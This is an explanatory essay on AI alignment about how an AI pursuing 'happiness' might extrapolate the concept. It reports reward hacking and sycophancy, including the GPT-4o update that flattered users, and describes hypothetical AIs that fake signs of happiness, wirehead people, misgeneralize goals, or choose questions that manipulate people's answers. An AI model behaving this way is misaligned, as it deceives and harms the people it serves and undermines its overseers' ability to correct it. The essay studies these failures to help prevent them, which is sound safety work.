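| The woman with the thalamic electrode, when she begged others to limit her access | Depends also on whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude | Depends on which state is more natural | Probably open, though addiction is a familiar case that resembles hers | No definite answer |

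The widow's case is the least worrying of the three. Anyone who knows her can say that she enjoyed the story and misses her husband, and it makes little difference whether we call her happy. The definition matters more for an AI whose goal is happiness, because it has a reason to keep her laughing if momentary pleasure counts, and a reason to help her through her grief if only her mood counts.

The accounts also disagree about what an AI could learn by studying the man with the electrode. Suppose it learns everything about his brain and about how the current feels. If Putnam's account is right and pleasure is the underlying state, the AI knows that he is happy. If Waismann is right, it may still have no answer, because the people who use the word "happy" haven't given one.

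## Rules that compute an answer from the signs

An AI whose job is to make people happy can't wait until English speakers have decided every open case, so its builders could give it an extrapolation rule. The simplest rules turn the signs into numbers and combine them, and the AI then does whatever gets the best result.

To see how these rules work, suppose the AI can do one of five things for a woman called Ruth:

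- Ordinary improvement: it helps her find a better job and see more of her friends.
- Forced smiles: it wires her face into a smile.
- Trained answers: it rewards her for saying she is happy until she says it automatically.
- Electrode: it stimulates a pleasure region in her brain. She says this is fairly nice, but she rarely smiles.
- Experience machine: it puts her in Nozick's tank, where she believes she is a famous novelist.

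The table gives Ruth's score on each sign, from 0 to 1. These are invented numbers, and different ones could change the results.

| Option | Smile | Report | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary improvement | .7 | .7 | .7 |
| Forced smiles | 1 | .3 | .3 |
| Trained answers | .4 | 1 | .3 |
| Electrode | .2 | .6 | 1 |
| Experience machine | .9 | .9 | .9 |

### One sign or the average

If the AI counts only one sign, it will fake that sign, because the fake scores 1 and ordinary improvement scores 0.7. It will wire Ruth's face if it counts only smiles, train her answers if it counts only reports, and use the electrode if it counts only brain activity.

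Averaging the three signs works better. Forced smiles score only .53, because the other two signs are still at .3. Trained answers score .57 and the electrode scores .60. Ordinary improvement scores .70, which beats all three fakes. But the experience machine scores .90, so the AI puts Ruth in the tank.

Most people would probably call Ruth happy in there, so the AI may not have misunderstood the word. But few of Weijers's students would have entered the machine, and the AI's builders may well feel they got something they didn't want.

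The average also gives less protection against the fakes than these numbers suggest. Suppose the AI combines two methods by training Ruth to give the highest possible report while the electrode is on. Her scores are then .2 for smiles, 1 for reports and 1 for brain activity. They average .73, so the AI prefers this to ordinary improvement, even though Ruth hardly ever smiles.

### The lowest score

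The AI could instead score each option by its lowest sign. Ordinary improvement then scores .7, forced smiles and trained answers .3, and the electrode .2. Training Ruth's answers while the electrode is on no longer raises the score, because her smile is still at .2.

Researchers who train chatbots have tested this rule on a similar problem. They score a chatbot's answers with reward models, which are programs that learn from human preferences how to score. A chatbot trained against a single reward model can learn to exploit that model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Combining several reward models could help, because they may make different mistakes.

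Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They combined the scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty was a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. For Ruth's forced smiles the variance is .11, so subtracting half of it lowers the score from .53 to .48.

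The researchers used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and picked the one with the best combined score. When they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training examples, picking by the average eventually produced worse answers, as judged by the larger model, but picking by the minimum or the penalised average did not.

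Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried groups of five reward models, and found that taking the lowest score worked less well than the other methods they tested, including the plain average. Combining the models made reward hacking less severe, but some mistakes remained because all five models made them. For example, chatbots trained to be helpful overused certain formulaic kinds of answer, and programs trained to write accurate summaries made them too short.

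The minimum has a further problem when a sign is missing for an innocent reason. The man with the paralysed face who enjoys a concert might score 0, .9 and .9. His minimum is 0, so on this rule his enjoyment counts for nothing. (The average gives him .60, the same as Ruth with the electrode, which isn't much better.)

Armstrong explains in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that an AI that maximises the minimum will sacrifice almost any amount of the other items on the list for a tiny chance of raising one that is already at the bottom. It would ruin the man's concert for a one-in-a-billion chance of making his face move. Armstrong thinks a weighted average of the possible goals is usually safer. Anyone with a good reason to prefer the minimum can specify how bad a low score would be and include that in the average.

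Elsewhere he describes a compromise called a smooth minimum. He would be content to put all his effort into reducing poverty, or all of it into preventing human extinction, if that did the most good. But he also values being generous and reading interesting books, and he would complain if he ended up never doing one of them again. For goals like these he wants the lower score to count for more, without the higher one counting for nothing. With three equally important signs that score u₁, u₂ and u₃, his formula becomes:

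(u₁e^(−u₁) + u₂e^(−u₂) + u₃e^(−u₃)) / (e^(−u₁) + e^(−u₂) + e^(−u₃))

The weight e^(−u) shrinks as u grows. For forced smiles, the smile gets a weight of .37 and the other two signs get .74 each. The result is .44, between the minimum of .30 and the average of .53.

However, the result depends on the units. If we score the same signs from 0 to 10, forced smiles get 3.0, which is almost exactly the minimum. So the builders would have to choose the size of a unit of smiling before they knew how cautious their AI would be.

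Armstrong has also suggested adding the logarithms of the scores. He imagines a superintelligence that learned its goal from videos of happy people and can't tell whether it should make people happy or make videos of happy people. With logarithms, doubling a small score is worth as much as doubling a large one, so the superintelligence has a reason to do some of both. It would make many useless videos, but also many people happy.

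This sort of hedging works well when the AI can pursue the possible goals side by side. But it doesn't keep Ruth out of the tank, because her three scores there are all .9. The average, the minimum and anything between them must also be .9, and the penalty for disagreement is 0.

### Typical cases and ideal cases

Another way to extend a concept is to compare new cases with a good example of it. According to prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's psychology research in the 1970s, some members of a category are more central than others. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is.

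Suppose a typical happy person scores .7 on every sign. The AI can measure how far each option is from those scores by squaring the three differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Ordinary improvement has a distance of 0, the machine .35 and the fakes between .58 and .64, so the AI chooses ordinary improvement.

The AI is right to reject the machine, but it does so for the wrong reason. It rejects the machine because Ruth would be happier in it than people typically are, and it would reject anything else that made her that happy. If she fell in love and reached .9 on every sign, the AI would have a reason to calm her down. It could also lower the machine's setting until she scored .7 on every sign, and then it would have no preference between the machine and the better job.

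To avoid this, the builders could replace the typical case with an ideal one that scores 1 on everything, so that getting happier always counts as an improvement. But the machine is only .17 away from the ideal, compared with .52 for ordinary improvement and at least .89 for the fakes, so the AI chooses the machine again.

People seem to use both kinds of comparison. Lawrence Barsalou's *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985) compared ordinary categories, such as birds, with categories formed to serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. Closeness to the average member helped predict which examples people considered typical in ordinary categories, but not in goal-based ones, where closeness to an ideal helped instead. The ideal diet food, for example, has no calories, although most foods dieters eat have some.

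A psychologist who describes people as happy may be using the word like "bird", but an AI that is trying to produce happiness is using it more like "foods to eat on a diet". So an AI that judged happiness by an ideal once it became a goal would be judging much as people do, even though comparing people with an ideal is what puts Ruth in the tank.

### Signs that the AI has set itself

None of these rules depends on why Ruth is smiling. A smile is evidence of happiness because happiness often causes smiles. If the AI has pulled up the corners of her mouth with a wire, the wire caused the smile, so it isn't evidence that she is happy. A common-cause rule therefore ignores any sign that the AI has set directly and averages the others. This rule fits the view that "happy" names a hidden state that causes the signs.

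Under this rule, forced smiles score .30, trained answers .35 and the electrode .40. These scores are lower than the averages of all three signs because the AI gets no credit for the sign it faked.

The common-cause rule also handles a case that the average and the minimum get wrong. Suppose the AI wires Ruth's face, trains her answers, and switches on an electrode that raises the brain reading without giving her any pleasure. She scores 1 on every sign, so the average and the minimum both rank her above the machine. The common-cause rule excludes all three signs, which leaves no evidence that she is happy. If the rule also excludes signs that an illness controls, the man at the concert scores .90.

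It still chooses the machine. The machine gives Ruth the experience of winning a literary prize, and her delight makes her smile and say how happy she is. Even if the AI has set her brain activity directly, her smile and her report average .90.

The table gives the results of all the rules that use more than one sign.

| Rule | Ordinary improvement | Forced smiles | Trained answers | Electrode | Experience machine |
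|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | .70 | .53 | .57 | .60 | .90 |
| Average minus half the variance | .70 | .48 | .52 | .55 | .90 |
| Smooth minimum (0-to-1 scale) | .70 | .44 | .48 | .50 | .90 |
| Minimum | .70 | .30 | .30 | .20 | .90 |
| Common cause | .70 | .30 | .35 | .40 | .90 |
| Distance from typical case (lower is better) | 0 | .64 | .58 | .59 | .35 |
| Distance from ideal case (lower is better) | .52 | .99 | .92 | .89 | .17 |

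The common-cause rule is probably the best of these, but it depends heavily on what "directly" means. An AI that tells Ruth a joke also changes her brain and moves her face, and nobody would want to ignore her laughter. If an AI instead persuades hotels to sack waiters who don't smile, it hasn't touched anyone's face, but the waiters' smiles are no more genuine than before. To apply the rule properly, the AI would have to judge whether people smiled because they were happy, which already requires knowing a good deal about what happiness is.

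### Adding true belief

If the trouble with the machine is that Ruth is wrong about her life, the builders could add a fourth score for true belief. She would get 0 in the machine and 1 everywhere else.

| Option | Average of four scores | Minimum of four scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary improvement | .775 | .7 |
| Forced smiles | .65 | .3 |
| Trained answers | .675 | .3 |
| Electrode | .70 | .2 |
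| Experience machine | .675 | 0 |
| Known bliss | 1 | 1 |

Without the last row, both rules now choose ordinary improvement. True belief makes up a quarter of the average when the weights are equal, but if its share were less than a sixth, the average would favor the machine again. If the AI told Ruth part of the truth, so that half her beliefs about her life were true, the machine would average .80 and win even with equal weights, though the minimum rule would still reject it.

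The last row describes a different sort of wireheading. Ruth lies in bed with an electrode that gives her intense pleasure. She fully understands her situation, including that she has no job and never sees her friends. She beams and says truthfully that she has never felt better. She scores 1 on all four, so both rules rank this above everything else, and the common-cause rule would too.

The builders could add a fifth score for doing things, but they might then need a sixth, just as Nozick's extra machines still left something out.

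*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) describes this pattern with a robot crossing a room. The robot loses a point for every turn it takes to reach a flag, so it runs over a baby on the way. Its designers add a penalty of 100 points for running over babies, and it runs over some vases instead. It does almost the same thing as before, but avoids the one thing the designers mentioned.

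Armstrong quotes a general explanation for this from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables, it will often push the others to extreme values. If true belief isn't on the list, the AI has no reason to protect it, and giving it up may be the easiest way to raise the things that are on the list. If true belief is added, the same problem applies to work and friendship, which are still missing.

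### A measure of splintering

Perhaps the AI could at least detect when its goal has become ambiguous. Armstrong has proposed a way to do this using a set of candidate rewards, each a possible account of what the AI should be trying to achieve. For Ruth, the candidates might be smiles, reports and brain activity.

The AI first works out how well each candidate r fits the reward R that its builders gave it in the labelled cases:

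f(r) = exp(−d(r,R) − c(r))

Here d(r,R) is how far the candidate is from the builders' labels, and c(r) is how complex it is. Both reduce the fit. If a candidate matches the labels perfectly and has a complexity of 1.1, its fit is e^(−1.1), or about .33. If its complexity is 2 instead, the fit is only .14. (There is no neutral way to measure complexity, for the same reason that there is no agreed way to measure naturalness.)

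All three signs match the labels in ordinary cases, so suppose that they are equally complex and each gets a weight of 1/3. The AI then calculates m(r), which is the most it could expect to achieve if it pursued only that candidate. Armstrong's measure of splintering is:

∑f(r)m(r) − m(∑f(r)r)

The first part is what the AI could get if it could use a different plan for each candidate. The second part is the most it can get from a single plan, judged by the weighted mix. The difference can't be negative, because no plan does better on a candidate than the best plan for that candidate. If the difference passes some threshold, it matters a great deal which candidate is right, and the AI should be cautious or ask people what they meant.

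| Options available | Best score on each sign alone | Best average | Splintering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary improvement and the three fakes | 1, 1, 1 | .70 | .30 |
| The same, plus the machine | 1, 1, 1 | .90 | .10 |
| The same, plus known bliss | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the threshold were .20, the AI would stop and ask as long as the fakes were the most exotic things it could do. Once it could build the machine, it would go ahead without asking. If known bliss were available, it would find no ambiguity.

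In one sense the measure is working as intended, since it is meant to show whether the best plan depends on which candidate is right. If one plan is best under all of them, the AI doesn't have to determine which is right, but this is reassuring only if the right candidate is on the list.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result about programs that judge chatbots' answers. If the true quality of an answer were lower and every judge overrated it by that much more, the scores would stay the same, and so would the disagreement between the judges. So nobody can detect an error that all the judges share by looking only at the scores. If Ruth's signs all read .9, her happiness might be .9, or it might be .2 with every sign reading .7 too high.

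Adding judges doesn't help much if they tend to make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab give a formula for the number of independent judges a panel is equivalent to, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of .5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to slightly less than two. It helps more to add an outside check, preferably two that work in different ways. For Ruth, one such check would be finding out whether her novel exists.

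Averaging is still worth doing. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging several imperfect rewards reduces reward hacking, because training on an average that is close to the true reward also improves performance on the true reward. But the proof measures closeness by the answers the chatbot tends to give before this training, so an average could be very accurate about those answers and still be wrong about something as unusual as a tank.

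Afrin and Shihab also show how much harm a longer search can do. Their limit on how far the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of answers compared. Leaving aside any fixed bias, searching a million answers instead of ten makes this limit less than two and a half times as large. This is encouraging for an AI with many plans to choose from only if very large errors are rare, as the limit assumes. If the AI designs new options after seeing how the old ones scored, very large errors must be just as rare among the new options. We don't know whether that would hold for a plan that puts people in tanks, because nobody has tested the signs of happiness on people in those conditions.

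### Leaving room for what people forgot

A wider set of candidate rewards could make the measure rise again. Suppose the AI considers five: smiles, reports, brain activity, true belief, and how much Ruth does for herself. On the last, ordinary improvement scores .7, the fakes score at most .7, and the machine and known bliss both score 0. If each candidate has a weight of 1/5, splintering rises from 0 to .14.

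The AI would now have some warning, though below the threshold of .20. It would also need to act on that warning, because known bliss still beats ordinary improvement on the average of all five scores, by .80 to .76. This works only because somebody thought to add the fifth candidate.

Armstrong therefore suggests that an AI should treat what people tell it as examples of what they value, not a complete list. The robot should infer from the baby that the room probably contains other things it shouldn't crush. In his example, it learns that people value about one object in six, and that each of those is worth 10 points. A route that loses 9 points for time and runs over two unknown objects then has an expected loss of 9 + 10 × 2/6, or about 12.3 points. The robot can compare this with the loss from longer routes that crush nothing.

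The robot can also learn that people underestimate how many things they care about. Suppose they first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, and each time the robot still crushes too many things they wanted. The robot could extrapolate from these corrections and assume that one in three matters, even if the people never raise their estimate that far.

An AI could treat Ruth in the same way. Suppose it gives some weight to whatever things the builders forgot to list, and assumes that ordinary improvement scores .7 on those things and known bliss scores 0. It would then choose ordinary improvement as long as the forgotten things made up about a quarter or more of what matters, even if it didn't know what they were.

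An AI that expects every unfamiliar option to score 0 on the forgotten things would reject many good ideas, including some that would make Ruth happier by anyone's standards. Wei Dai raised a related objection in the comments on Armstrong's post, arguing that an AI that pursues a mixture of possible values forever could waste enormous resources on things people turn out not to value. It might even obstruct people trying to work out what they really want, since they might then want to change its goal. Armstrong replied that it can be worth accepting a known loss to avoid the probable disaster of maximising the wrong thing.

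Abram Demski doubts that this kind of uncertainty is enough. The robot's problem is an example of Goodhart's law, roughly the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski withdraws his earlier claim that averaging over possible goals solves even a mild form of the problem, in which the highest-scoring option tends to have a score that is too high.

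### Goals that suddenly become easy

In 2026, Armstrong suggested another warning sign. If a possible goal suddenly becomes very easy to achieve, it may be only a proxy for what people wanted. For example, if the AI learns to wire faces and can produce a thousand smiles in an afternoon, it should suspect that people wanted something other than smiles.

This suggestion covers the cases that the measure of splintering misses. As the machine and then known bliss become available, splintering falls from .30 to .10 and then to 0. The best average Ruth can get rises from .70 to .90 and then to 1, so an AI that watched for sudden increases in that average would notice both changes.

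It would also raise false alarms, because good inventions make things easier too. An AI that distrusted every sudden improvement would have distrusted the relief that Helen Mayberg's first patient felt. It might also miss a slow change for the worse, if the AI's power to fake the signs grew a little each year. So a sudden improvement is a good reason for the AI to investigate or ask people, but the AI can't determine the answer from the improvement alone.

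### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI ran into a mild version of these problems when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

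OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which rate each answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, much like the "happy" clicks in Armstrong's example. A user who clicks thumbs-up is reporting that they were pleased, which is close to reporting happiness but not quite the same.

The company's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This could happen when a system combines signals by weight. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an honest answer scores .8 on the main signal and .5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores .4 and .9. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once thumbs ratings make up more than half of the total weight.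 OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. But tests of this kind partly rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so they could easily share the bias of the new reward signal. OpenAI's other automatic tests also looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said that launching it was "the wrong call".

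The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

People disagree about how to use thumbs-up data. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said that including it at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong (quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*). OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on its own focus on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should make flattery less rewarding, since people may tire of it. But a more capable AI could still learn to produce long-term satisfaction by other means.

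OpenAI also said it would now block a launch because of its testers' judgement, even when the measurements looked good.

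## Rules that rely on human judgement

The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had noticed something that OpenAI's measurements missed. This suggests another extrapolation rule, in which the AI asks people whenever a case is unclear. But people can't answer questions about every possible case, so the AI has to notice which cases are unclear and find the few questions that would settle them.

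### HappyFaces

In 2022 Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong worked, released a test of this ability called HappyFaces. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes how an algorithm first learns from labelled photographs in which every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. These photographs don't show whether the algorithm should recognise expressions or read words.

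The algorithm then receives unlabelled photographs, including some in which the face and the word conflict. It has to build two classifiers from them, one that sorts by expression and one that sorts by word, without being told to look for these features. Finally, it can show a person an unsmiling face marked HAPPY and ask for the right label. If the person says "sad", the algorithm learns that its goal is to recognise expressions, as well as how to label that photograph.

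The task is harder when few of the unlabelled photographs contain a conflict. When 10% of them did, the company's best method scored .925, where 1 is perfect. Its average score across shares from 0 to 30% was .903. An algorithm can get .75 without separating the features, so these scores are less impressive than they look. For example, if both of its classifiers rely on the word, it will classify every word and half the faces correctly.

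The developers compared their method with one published earlier that year in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). The paper gives the example of an algorithm that has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand. The method trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head is trained to label the training pictures correctly, but also to give answers on unlabelled pictures that are statistically independent of the other heads' answers. One head may then learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The method finds the pictures on which the heads' answers differ most, such as a cow in a desert. A person labels these pictures, and the method keeps the head that got the most right. In tests where the misleading feature had always matched the label during training, it did better with four new labels than two other methods did with 128.

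Lee and colleagues chose independence because complete disagreement wouldn't guarantee that the heads use different features. A head that simply reversed another head's answers would disagree with it about everything while looking at the same thing. But independence is a poor target when conflicts are rare. They measure dependence by mutual information:

I = ∑ p(a,b) log₂[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Here a and b are the two heads' answers, and I is their mutual information, which is 0 when they are independent. If half the HappyFaces photographs contain a conflict, the word doesn't help predict the expression, so the correct pair of classifiers has a mutual information of 0. If only 10% contain one, and smiling and unsmiling faces are equally common, the correct pair has a mutual information of 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1, so the method penalises the pair it should find.

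### Progress since 2022

Later work has relaxed this assumption. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via* (2025) describes a method, ACE, that only requires users to set a minimum for how often two concepts disagree in the new data. Another method, D-BAT, works best when the concepts that matched in training are opposed in the new data.

*Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* tested the older methods and found them very sensitive to the unlabelled data, the choice of network and the network's earlier training. Using more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement. This last result is discouraging for happiness, which has at least three signs. Li (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, warns that a model often relies on several misleading features at once, and that correcting one can make it rely more on the others.

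Researchers have also extended the tests to text. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* trains language models on pairs of features that always occur together. The pairs are drawn from a list of 37 features, including lying.

An AI also needs examples in which the signs conflict, ideally before it can create such conflicts in people. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* found that an image generator trained on pictures in which certain features always appeared together could still combine them in new ways at some stages of training. An AI might get its examples similarly, by imagining the man with the electrode and asking about him in advance.

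*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applies ACE to an agent that plays a video game instead of sorting pictures. The agent gets a reward for collecting a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent can't tell whether the reward is for the coin or for reaching the end. In the test levels, the coin can be anywhere and the agent gets no rewards. The table shows how often four agents collected the coin.

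| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of the two possible goals | 65.42% |
| Asks a person one question, then pursues the goal they chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent did barely better than random movement, and would jump against the wall at the end with the coin in plain view behind it. Averaging the goals helped, though less than asking did. However, the results cover only one game and come from the company that owns the algorithm.

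Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an AI can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specified the right one. This happened to the standard agent, since its reward was always for the coin.

### How many questions are enough

One question is enough in HappyFaces only because the algorithm chooses between just two readings of the labels. The labels fit four readings, since the right answer could depend on the smile, the word, both together, or at least one of them. If a person says that an unsmiling face marked HAPPY is "sad", this rules out the word alone and "at least one", but leaves open whether a smile is enough without the word. Settling that requires a second question, about a smiling face marked SAD.

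For happiness, 64 concepts fit the ordinary cases, so the AI would need six answers, one for each kind of split case. If true belief were added as a fourth feature, it would need 14. This is still manageable, but the number of answers more than doubles with each new feature.

The AI also has to decide what counts as a feature. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview, Armstrong describes pictures with one handwritten digit above another, where both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but a computer could sort the pictures equally well by any small piece of a curve. He says new pictures show which features to separate. If a zero appears above a one, the top and bottom digits matter, but pictures that mix half of one digit with half of another would call for different features.

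On this view, the AI needs to ask only about combinations that can actually occur, but an AI that can rearrange brains decides which ones occur.

A commenter on *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* worried that two classifiers might not be enough to prepare for every possible split. The developers replied that they intended HappyFaces as a toy model of software that helps engineers notice such problems, and that the engineers would bring their own knowledge of the subject.

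### Questions that choose the answer

Armstrong describes a more serious problem. Suppose the AI could ask people either of two questions, and their answers would lead it to very different goals. If it can predict both answers, it can choose its own goal by choosing which question to ask.

For example, the AI could ask Ruth's friends, "May I give Ruth an implant that she says she enjoys?" Or it could ask, "May I run a current through Ruth's brain instead of helping her see more of you?" Both questions describe the electrode truthfully, but the friends might say yes to the first and no to the second. If so, an AI that finds it easier to implant an electrode than to help Ruth see her friends has a reason to ask the first question.

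Weijers's surveys suggest that rewording a scenario to remove bias can noticeably change people's answers. An AI trying to introduce bias could presumably change them much more.

Armstrong suggests giving the AI examples of honest and manipulative questions, so that it can prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. If the AI isn't sure about a question, it can ask people whether they find the question manipulative, but it could steer those answers too. He expects that a sufficiently powerful AI could eventually get any answer from people using only questions that meet every standard of honesty they have given it. At that point people can't teach it anything more by answering, and it has to rely on its own judgement. He would add an extra layer of caution.

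A simpler precaution is to ask different people both versions of the question. If the answers differ, the AI should conclude that people have no settled view, and it should not base its goal on either answer. Someone other than the AI could also write the questions, but that person would depend on the AI for the facts, at least about anything the AI understands better than people do.

In 2026 Armstrong argued that nobody can fully define what it means to inform a person properly. A list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but useless, so the AI has to summarize and judge which facts are important enough to include. Pressuring a person is just as hard to define. People would want the AI to say "do this or your child dies; no time to explain" if it were true, but not if the AI had let the danger arise in order to say it.

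### Before and after the electrode

The same person can answer even a fair question differently at different times. Suppose a man says life with an electrode in his brain wouldn't be real happiness. An AI implants one anyway, and he then says he has never been happier and was foolish to object.

The man gave his earlier answer before the electrode was turned on, so the AI can't have used the current to produce that answer. This is a good reason to trust it, and it is why Hibbard's 2014 scheme relies on earlier judgements. But the man had not yet felt what the electrode does. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a similar difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014), where she imagines having the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have already done it, and they all say that life as a vampire is wonderful and that no human could understand it. She can't find out whether they are right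 without becoming a vampire, and the change might also alter what she cares about.

The man's later answer is better informed than his earlier one because he now knows what the current feels like, but the current may have caused his approval as well as his pleasure. If the AI counts only later answers, it has a reason to look for whatever makes people approve most strongly of what has happened to them.

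The AI could combine the two answers, but the next table shows why this isn't enough. It gives each person's opinion of an intervention.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An anxious man who wants treatment, and whom it helps | In favour | In favour |
| A depressed woman who refuses treatment because she thinks nothing can help, and whom it helps | Against | In favour |
| A contented man with an electrode that makes him love having it | Against | In favour |
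| A Parkinson's patient who accepts a drug and loses his savings gambling | In favour | Against |

The depressed woman and the contented man give the same pair of answers. Many people would say that she is happier and would doubt it about him, but no rule that looks only at the two answers can separate them. If the AI needs approval both before and after, it counts neither as happier. If later approval is enough, it counts both. (Whether it may treat either of them against their will is a further question.)

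To distinguish them, the AI has to assess how the intervention affected each person's judgement. Depression makes people expect too little from treatment, so the woman may judge better afterwards. The electrode may have impaired the man's judgement. But this assessment requires a standard of good judgement about happiness, which the AI was supposed to learn from people.

A third possibility is to ask people who have experienced both states and are not under the current's influence when they answer. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill similarly proposed ranking pleasures by the preferences of people who had experienced both. The German patient almost qualifies, but his electrode was still running when he asked for more current. A patient with the current off would have to rely on memory, and the colonoscopy patients remembered even a recent experience inaccurately. The test also can't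 work if the change is permanent.

### Idealised judgement

One possible rule is that the AI should go by what people would say if they knew more and reasoned better. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He gives the example of a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, wrongly thinking it holds the diamond. A helpful AI that knew the diamond was in box B would give him box B.

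This works well when people are wrong about a fact. If the builders believed that compulsive gamblers feel constant pleasure, better-informed versions of them would correct the mistake. But people could know everything about the man with the electrode and still disagree about whether he is happy.

Yudkowsky saw that people's idealised wishes might conflict, and wanted the AI to act only where they converge. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If their wishes about the electrode conflicted, the AI might therefore do nothing, which would at least mean that it didn't wire everyone's brain.

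The result may also depend on how the AI idealises people. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that one could start with people's particular values and fit them to their general principles, or start with the principles and adjust the values to match. Suppose Ruth's sister believes people are the best judges of their own happiness, but also that Ruth wouldn't be happy lying in bed with an electrode. In known bliss, Ruth says she is very happy. If the AI starts with the sister's judgement about Ruth, it has to add an exception to her principle, whereas if it starts with the principle, it concludes that the sister was wrong about Ruth. The sister might accept either conclusion once she had reached it.

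Armstrong doesn't expect every concept to have a single best extension. The concept of temperature, for example, began with things feeling hot or cold, and now has at least two successors, neither of which is a mistake. Physicists define temperature by how a system's energy changes with its entropy (roughly, its disorder), while psychologists study how warm things feel. "Happiness" might likewise lead to one concept for affect and another for life satisfaction.

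He is more hopeful about morality. He argues that a fairly straight line runs from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the men who wrote those words didn't intend it. This is a good example of people extending a value far beyond its original use. But the line looks straight partly because we know where it ended and approve of the result. To choose between several possible extensions of "happiness", the AI would need some way to recognise the right one before anyone had adopted it.

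### Holding back in split cases

If neither questions nor idealised judgement gives a clear answer, the AI could be cautious. Under the simplest version of this rule, it would count someone as happy only if smiles, reports and brain activity all indicate happiness, and it would avoid producing cases where the signs disagree.

Like scoring by the lowest sign, this would stop the AI from faking Ruth's happiness, but it would also ignore the man with the paralysed face. If the AI were giving out free concert tickets, it would give them to people who smile, so people with Möbius syndrome and many people with Parkinson's disease would miss out, even though most of them could tell the AI how they feel.

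The AI can avoid much of this harm by treating conflicts that it causes differently from conflicts that already existed. It didn't paralyse the man's face, and the reason he isn't smiling is clear, so it can rely on his report. But this distinction doesn't help people whom only an unusual intervention can help. Mayberg's first patient got better because doctors put electrodes in her brain, and an AI with a strict rule against producing happiness in unfamiliar ways would have left her depressed.

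How sure the AI should be before it acts depends on what people stand to gain or lose. Suppose the probability that an intervention would make someone happy is p, the benefit if it does is G, and the loss if it doesn't is L. Acting is better than holding back, on average, if:

p > L / (G + L)

If the loss would be 4 and a contented person would gain 1, the AI should be more than 80% sure. If a severely depressed person would gain 6, 40% is enough. A single threshold for everyone would therefore be least fair to people who are suffering most. (The formula assumes that the AI can estimate all three numbers, which is optimistic when people disagree about what happiness is.)

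L is lower when a trial is reversible. Mayberg's patient, for example, could compare how she felt with and without the current, and her doctors could have stopped the treatment if it hadn't helped. An AI could begin with such trials, with the person's consent, long before it was sure enough to do anything permanent or to treat millions of people.

The AI also has to tell which new cases call for caution. Almost everything it encounters is new in some respect, so it would hardly ever act if it stopped each time. Some differences are trivial, as in Armstrong's example of a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. The AI needs to notice when a difference matters to people's values, which requires some understanding of those values.

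### Knowing what people mean

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of human writing and can already discuss happiness in detail. The AI could perhaps use the concept of happiness it has learned this way and rarely need to ask people.

The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that a computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. (If Berridge is right, the drip would mostly make people want things.) Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, attacked such scenarios in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). His argument is roughly this:

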